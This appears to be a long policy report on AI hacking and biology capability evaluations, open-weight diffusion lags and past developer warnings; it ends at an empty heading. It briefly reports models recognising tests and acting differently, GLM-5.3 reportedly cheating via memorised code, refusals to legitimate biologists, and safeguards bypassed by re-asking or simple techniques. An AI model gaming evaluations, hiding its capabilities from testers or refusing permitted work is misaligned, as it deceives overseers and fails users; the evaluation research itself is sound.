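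Doubling the time a task takes humans may not always add the same difficulty for an AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured while models progress through the easier range could overestimate how fast they will progress through the harder one.

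METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful.

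Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is larger still in real work. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, which suggest much shorter horizons than the benchmarks do. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's results. These findings are a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do any two-day job. They are less reassuring about hacking, because models have improved fastest on tasks with immediate feedback, and an attacker can usually tell at once whether a password works or a program has crashed.

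### The simulated company network

A real intrusion combines many skills that short tasks test one at a time. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had never finished but averaged 16. The step count was therefore a better warning than the completion rate, which went from zero to 30% with no intermediate result, though two months still gives defenders very little time.

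Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a rise in the success rate at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to produce this improvement. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported first results in which GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later reported 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a difference of one or two successes could easily be chance.

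### How results depend on tokens

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones, 40 times the limit in its narrow suite. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete the attack.

Extra tokens don't help every model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of steps completed against the tokens spent by five models. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low share, probably because it couldn't do the remaining steps. The newer Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top, while the earlier version was still improving when it reached the limit.

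On the shorter hacking tasks, success grows roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about five percentage points per doubling. The total gain could take the model across a capability threshold it had seemed well below.

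The token limit affects the time horizon even more. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the frontier's 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger limit, because newer models make better use of long attempts. At that ratio, a doubling time of five months at the smaller limit would be about three months at the larger one. AISI's surprise in spring 2026 may therefore have come partly from its own token limit, which hid some of the progress.

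AISI found that the tokens an agent needs for a task rise nearly in proportion to the time a person would take. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long one millions, and a week's work billions. Small token budgets therefore hide agents' ability on the longest tasks first, because a fixed limit that leaves plenty of room for short tasks makes long ones impossible.

Outside hacking, the effect varies a great deal. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five other benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual.

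| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
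| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is the clear exception, since a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. A model that answers a medical question can't run an experiment to check the answer. The same may be true of some advice on biological weapons. A modest budget would then be enough for those tests, but testers would need to try a larger one before assuming so. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 12 points even though it, too, gave models no tools.

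Feedback explains part of that rise. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 15.5 points when the researchers told models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they did not. Attackers often get such feedback from the system they are attacking.

### What a single compute figure leaves out

Estimates of the compute needed for a dangerous use usually refer to training compute. These results show that the same trained model can fail or succeed depending on how much compute its user uses to run it. Any estimate of training compute therefore has to specify the number of tokens per attempt, the number of attempts and the success rate that counts as dangerous.

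A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by using more inference compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute tenfold raises the inference compute needed for the same result by a factor of about 25 (10^1.4). As a made-up example, if a model trained with 10^26 FLOP needs 30 million tokens for an attack, one trained with 10^25 FLOP would need as much inference compute as the larger model uses for about 750 million tokens. The factor of 25 is an average over tasks, however, and larger models gain more from each token on long, difficult tasks. A model may also lack an ability that more tokens can't replace, as Sonnet 4.5's flat curve suggests.

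Running a capable model takes little compute or money. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token would need about 2 × 10^19 operations to process 100 million tokens, ignoring the added work for long texts. That is one five-millionth of a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and one A100 chip at its full rated speed would finish it in 18 hours. On AISI's narrow tasks, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

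Low success rates are less reassuring when attempts are this cheap. Irregular recommends calculating the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. In AISI's example, the model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens per attempt and 30% of the time with 50 million, so it uses 40 million tokens per success with the smaller budget and about 167 million with the larger one. An attacker might therefore do better with many short attempts than with a few long ones, but only if the model has some chance of succeeding against the chosen target and failed attempts don't alert anyone. A 5% success rate across a test suite could mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others.

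### Gains from better tools and prompts

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, keep notes and divide a job into parts. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold and instructions for one leading model, and its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points without any retraining. With the better scaffold, the model reached a 25% success rate using 13% of the tokens it needed with the ordinary one.

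On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, the advantage of the best scaffolds peaked at almost 40% in late 2024. It has since shrunk, possibly because newer models manage their own work better or because the test became too easy.

A testing schedule that depends only on effective compute misses improvements in scaffolds. If someone publishes a better scaffold a month after a developer tests a model, the model becomes more dangerous while its training compute stays the same. Google DeepMind's additional requirement to retest after three months of progress in fine-tuning was more sensible in this respect, because it allowed for improvements made after training.

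One calculation can combine all these corrections. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an 80% horizon of 40 hours with a large token budget, and the developer tests every six months. The table shows the highest test result at which the developer could safely wait.

| What the developer allows for | Horizon doubles every 8 months | Every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth until the next test | 24 hours | 17 hours |
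| Also six months to build safeguards | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| Also a test that understates the horizon sevenfold | 2 hours | 1 hour |

The sevenfold understatement comes from dividing AISI's 14-hour figure by its 2-hour figure. It affects the estimate more than the choice of trend does, and a developer can largely remove it by paying for longer tests. The 40-hour danger level is the least supported number, because nobody has shown what time horizon a particular attack requires.

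### A harder network

AISI spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Unlike The Last Ones, where AISI planted weaknesses, Zero Energy has no planted route, and its protections include encrypted internal traffic and software that detects malicious programs. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

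On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved the cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The specialists who knew the test best had two years of trend data but still overestimated how long it would remain unsolved.

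Without a planted route, testers also have no fixed list of steps to count, so they may lose the partial scores that gave some warning on The Last Ones. A more realistic test can therefore give less early warning, unless testers find other signs of progress to record.

The models needed few resources. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra's median attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429, about 2.6 times as much for the same result.

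Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off one of Windows' main password protections, which didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. The network was small, and nobody was watching it. On the other hand, AISI thinks better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human assistant could improve the results.

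The most important limitation of these tests is the lack of defenders. On The Last Ones, a model could set off every alarm without penalty. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now need people who try to detect and stop the attack. Such tests are much more expensive, and their results depend on how good the defenders are, which will make it harder to compare one year's models with the next.

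Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, so a low score may not reflect what they would do in real use.

### Trials with people

A model may carry out a whole hacking attack, but a person still has to do the laboratory work in biology, so testers there also need to measure uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes Active Site's trial with 153 novices in full. In the trial, 5.2% of the novices with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

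Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the individual tasks. They estimated that a language model made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. Even a small uplift could matter if it applied to every step, because someone 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks would be 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. The completion rates show no sign of such an effect, but about nine successes in total are too few to rule it out.

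AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those with only the internet, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, the figure for the group with a model would be 54%. The best models also scored almost 90% higher than human experts on AISI's questions about fixing failed experiments. Together with Active Site's trial, these results suggest that in mid-2025 models helped novices plan an experiment far more than they helped them carry it out.

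That may have changed, since AISI says that novices in its unpublished studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though this may be because they were more determined.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard design with three groups: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. They define uplift as

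U = performance with the model / performance without it

which for the completion rates in Active Site's trial is 5.2 / 6.6, or about 0.8. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite, and they recommend treating that as a serious warning.

They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, and suggest a fivefold uplift as an example. If its two groups were about equal in size, Active Site's trial met that standard for the completion rate, because it would almost certainly have detected a rise from 6.6% to 33%. But it had only about a one in four chance of detecting a doubling, which could still matter for a weapon that kills many people.

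Trials take months, and by the time the results are out developers have released newer models. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose to predict uplift from benchmark scores with a regression:

U ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on a public benchmark, and each β measures how much a higher score on that benchmark adds to uplift. Researchers would estimate the β values from past trials and use them to predict the uplift from new models. They would run new trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a set level.

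There is too little data to make this idea work yet, although benchmarks are much cheaper than trials. Each trial of one model provides a single value of U, and a regression on five benchmarks needs well over five trials with comparable tasks and participants. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, so it would be hard to tell which one matters. Virology scores had already reached the level of top specialists by the time Active Site's novices showed no clear benefit, and a regression fitted to earlier, more optimistic studies would probably have predicted a large one. The regression would also give new models nearly the same prediction once they all scored close to 100%, as the best ones already do on AISI's longest hacking tasks.

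## How fast capabilities spread after they first appear

Testers can find out when a frontier model first has a dangerous capability. The time defenders then have to prepare depends on how soon other people can train or download an equally good model. Training one usually takes years to become cheap enough for a small organisation, whereas open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within months.

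### What a fixed budget buys

Pilz and colleagues model the case in which people can use only what they train themselves. A developer invests an amount i in training. Chip prices determine how many operations the money buys, and algorithms determine how well a model trained with those operations performs:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

As the price performance of hardware (f_h) and the efficiency of algorithms (f_a) improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvements also produce a performance effect, in which everyone, including the largest investors, can train a better model for the same money.

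Suppose a capability costs $100 million to create today, and better chips and algorithms together divide the cost of training by four each year. A company with $1 million can reproduce the capability after 3.3 years (log 100 divided by log 4), and a hobbyist with $10,000 can do so after 6.6 years. By the time the company succeeds, $100 million buys the equivalent of a training run 100 times as large as the original. The largest investors therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and they have moved on to the next before anyone else catches up.

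The largest investors also double their spending on training compute every two years, according to an estimate cited by Pilz and colleagues. Two years from now, a leader with $200 million could create a more demanding capability, and the company with $1 million would need 3.8 years to follow.

That lead can help defenders. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the model, Heim and Pilz call the time before others catch up the "critical period" and suggest that leading companies use it to warn governments and build defensive tools. For example, a company could use its best model to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Biology may favour the attacker more, since even an excellent protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

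### Where the model breaks down

The simple version of the model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that nobody uses anyone else's models. Leaders benefit when methods don't spread equally. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about the design of GPT-4 in 2023. When developers withhold these details, methods spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies.

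Performance ceilings, by contrast, help smaller developers catch up. Software for reading handwritten digits has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending buys almost no improvement. If a dangerous task has such a ceiling, the leader won't have a much better model for defence, although it can still run more copies. The leader also has less of an advantage in specialised models such as AlphaFold, because they need little compute.

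The model also leaves out the spread of capabilities through copying. Meta could not take Llama 2 back after releasing its parameters in July 2023. Closed models can also be stolen, which measurements of open-weight models would not capture. Paid access through a developer's own servers is safer because the developer can still monitor and block users.

### How fast the training requirement falls

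The yearly rates in this table follow from measurements that Pilz and colleagues collected.

| What stayed fixed | Period | Total fall | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to match AlexNet, an image classifier | 2012–2019 | 97.7% | 1.7-fold |
| Compute for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs | 2012–2022 | Half every nine months | 2.5-fold |
| Cost of 93% accuracy on ImageNet | 2017–2021 | Over $1,000 to $5 | 3.8-fold |
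| Cost of matching GPT-3 | 2020–2022 | 90% | 3.2-fold |

The compute figures measure only better algorithms, while the cost figures also reflect cheaper chips. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, or about 1.4-fold growth a year. Multiplying that by the 2.5-fold algorithmic gain on ImageNet gives a 3.5-fold gain, close to the measured fall in cost. The GPT-3 figure is less certain because it comes from a company's claim about its own training.

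For language models, a common estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of three each year. Another estimate is a factor of about six, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. That range is hard to narrow because developers change their algorithms, data and compute at the same time.

The next table applies these rates for three years to a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP. The costs start from Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million, and the last column assumes that chip price performance keeps doubling every two years.

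| Yearly fall | Compute after three years | Cost at today's chip prices | Cost with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | $70 million | $25 million |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.6 million | $900,000 |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | $320,000 | $115,000 |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10^20 FLOP | $560 | $200 |

At three- or sixfold, a small company could afford the training run after three years, but most individuals could not. At 50-fold, almost anyone could, so whom a defence has to stop depends heavily on which figure is right.

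Comparisons of particular models suggest even faster falls. Epoch AI publishes models' estimated training compute and their scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The models in each row below have similar scores.

| Closed model | Later open-weight model | Time between them | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025), 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 months | 8 |
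| GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 months | 11 |
| Grok 4, 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 months | 86 |

Converted to yearly rates, these ratios would range from about 170 to several thousand, far too high to come from steady progress in algorithms. The ratios largely reflect differences between developers, and Epoch AI labels the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. A developer can also train its model on answers from another developer's stronger model, a practice known as distillation, and so benefit from the compute used to train that model.

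The falling compute needed for training can't alone explain why open-weight models follow closed models so closely. Over four months, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by about 30% if it drops threefold a year and 45% if it drops sixfold, yet the open-weight models in the table used roughly a tenth of the closed models' compute or less.

### The lag on general tests

The diffusion lag is the time a capability takes to reach open-weight models after it first appears in a frontier model. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months on its index. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months, or 8 points on the index, for the period since January 2026.

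*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates such a lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure. It matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already scored 60.

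Open-weight models may therefore take longer than four months to match today's frontier, even though they lag it by four months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Open-weight models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, gained 3.4 points in the 12 weeks between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take more than six months, though two models are a weak basis for a trend.

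The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days later.

*How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, probably in part because developers can tune models to tests they have seen. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the lag would be nearly eight. The post also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them may use outside hosting companies whose versions of open-weight models perform worse.

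The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old closed model overall but a four-month-old one on hacking.

### The lag on hacking

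In July 2026, the British institute AISI published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave each model five attempts at 70 of its short hacking tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparison with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
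| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI put the overall lag of the leading open-weight models at 4 to 7 months. Its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The longer lag on the simulated network is weaker evidence than the results on short tasks, because AISI used only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

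AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But it warned that its results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 just as quickly.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repetition helps only if the model sometimes succeeds.

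Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. Someone who has downloaded a model can also retrain it not to refuse, and the developer can't monitor or ban them.

### Kimi K3's results on exploits

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its parameters by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model gets partial credit for intermediate stages, such as crashing the program. The final stage is an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to run the attacker's own commands.

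| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the model could run its own commands | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The lag was very short on this test, but open-weight models had not caught up at all on complete exploits. The two institutes called their assessment preliminary and based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

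The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives a possible explanation for the gap. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so those outputs would have taught Kimi K3 much more about programming than about exploits. The accusation is unproven, and a company could get the same uneven results by focusing its own training on ordinary programming.

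### What changed with GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Because a developer can generate its own training experience, blocking the outputs that a rival could copy gives only limited protection. Z.ai delayed releasing the parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, which gave defenders very little extra time.

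GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai attributing all of the improvement to later training. Someone watching for a new large pre-training run would not have seen one. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for such a small model's results is that Z.ai is very good at training models.

Anthropic's tests found a much smaller gap on exploits than the joint evaluation had found for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough that it could be chance (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview in April, so an open-weight model matched it on this measure in about five months. By then Mythos Preview no longer represented the frontier well,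 since the leading American models in the joint evaluation had built complete exploits for about half the tasks.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so independent tests are especially useful.

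Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-5.5, ran one such test. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests. Irregular had seen the same progression begin in closed models with GPT-5.2, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

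Irregular also examined successful runs by GLM-5.3 on a test of finding flaws in open-source software, and found that the model had used code memorized in training in about 80% of them. The model may therefore be worse at finding flaws in unfamiliar programs than its score suggests. Closed models did the same, so it is unclear how much this distorts the lag.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) combined hacking results into a separate index. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

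### Choosing a lag for each defence

These estimates differ because they measure different things. A broad index averages over many skills, and an open-weight model can do well on it while lacking the one skill an attack needs. Lags also tend to look shorter on easy or familiar tasks than on long ones. The lag can be short just after a strong open-weight release, then grow for months until the next one.

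A planner should therefore choose the measurement closest to the step that the defence is meant to block.

| Defence | What to plan around | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Making company networks harder to break into | Lag on hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Installing security updates | Time between publication of a fix and its installation | Open-weight models can already exploit this gap |
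| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Lag on biology tests, or the general lag if there is none | 3 to 4 months in general, perhaps nearly twice that |
| Detecting misuse on rented chips | Time until an equally good model runs on a home computer | A year or less |
| Restricting who can train a dangerous model | Yearly fall in training compute | About 3- to 6-fold, very uncertain |
| Preventing theft of a closed model | Time until a thief can use the copied parameters | Almost none |

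Two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, by 1 December 2026. If open-weight models follow four to seven months later, one should be able to do the same in roughly April to July 2027. It could take longer, because open-weight models have been slower to match closed ones on long attacks, but an electricity company that would suffer badly from preparing too late should plan for April.

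Security updates are more urgent now that open-weight models can exploit software flaws. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can no longer justify delays by assuming that open-weight models lack this ability. They can protect users by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

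AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields, so a biosecurity planner shouldn't assume a lag of four to seven months. The general lag is only a substitute for now, and it makes sense to plan around the low end of its range when a late defence could lead to many deaths.

The estimate for home computers comes from Epoch AI research published in August 2025, which found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Puri's work supports this, finding that the model size needed for a fixed score fell tenfold in a year. A cloud company can refuse to rent chips to a suspected attacker, but that helps little once the attacker can run the model at home.

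In the hypothetical example from the beginning, an open-weight model took 12 months to match the first frontier model, and the defence took 18 months to build. If the lag is instead the measured four to seven months, a government that waited until it saw the capability would finish the defence 11 to 14 months after the open-weight model caught up. Even if it started on the day of the forecast, ten months before the frontier model appeared, it would finish one to four months late.

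## What happened when warnings came

Several times since 2019, an AI company has warned that one of its own models might be dangerous and has held something back as a result. The dates of these cases show how much time each warning gave people to prepare defences, and how much of that work they finished before the time ran out.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and send spam in bulk. It based this fear mainly on the fluency of sample texts and its staff's judgement of what someone could do with them.

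OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Outside researchers used the nine months to study how convincing the model's texts were and how well software could detect them. In August, two computer science graduates published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing, so the delay in effect lasted about six months. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

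Many AI researchers thought OpenAI's warning was premature, and some called it a publicity stunt. It did come too early, since no wave of machine-written propaganda followed after the full model became available for anyone to download in November 2019. But the risk OpenAI described was real, since even small models have proved politically persuasive in experiments Puri cites. The false alarm delayed researchers' access by a few months and probably made later warnings easier to dismiss.

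### Biology in 2025

By 2025, developers had better evidence, though it was still inconclusive. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards its policy reserves for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The company had ruled out this capability in every earlier model. It could not rule it out in Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having established that the model was that capable. In one of its trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

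In July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies added safeguards once their tests could no longer rule out danger, rather than waiting for a test to show it. That is sensible when a false alarm does little harm, and here a false alarm mostly meant that some legitimate biologists got refusals. Later evidence hasn't settled whether the precaution was necessary, since models did very well on virology questions but gave the novices in Active Site's study no clear help in the laboratory.

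The safeguards were ready on the day of release, partly because Anthropic had outlined that level of protection 20 months earlier in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. They included software that checks questions and answers in real time and blocks dangerous ones. Such filters don't prevent the misuse of open-weight models.

Defences outside the companies have progressed much more slowly. A seller of synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The US government published voluntary guidance on such screening in 2010. In 2024, it told federally funded researchers to buy only from sellers that screen, starting in 2025. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a revision of that policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025.

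The screening software also needs updates. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. The team had found the weakness in 2023 and, before publishing, helped the programs' makers distribute a fix. The improved programs still missed about 3% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought mandatory screening and well-protected closed models would together remove most of the added risk from AI. Nearly all the progress since that survey has been on protecting the models.

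### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Hacking is the best-documented case because the warning came with a large defensive programme with public results. The first sign came on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), the model had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code, using standard tools and no special instructions.

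Two months later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

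Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders access to the model before anyone else. The first group included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also warned that the defensive work might take years, while AI capabilities would advance substantially within months, so by its own estimate defenders needed more time than they had.

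### 530 reports and 75 patches

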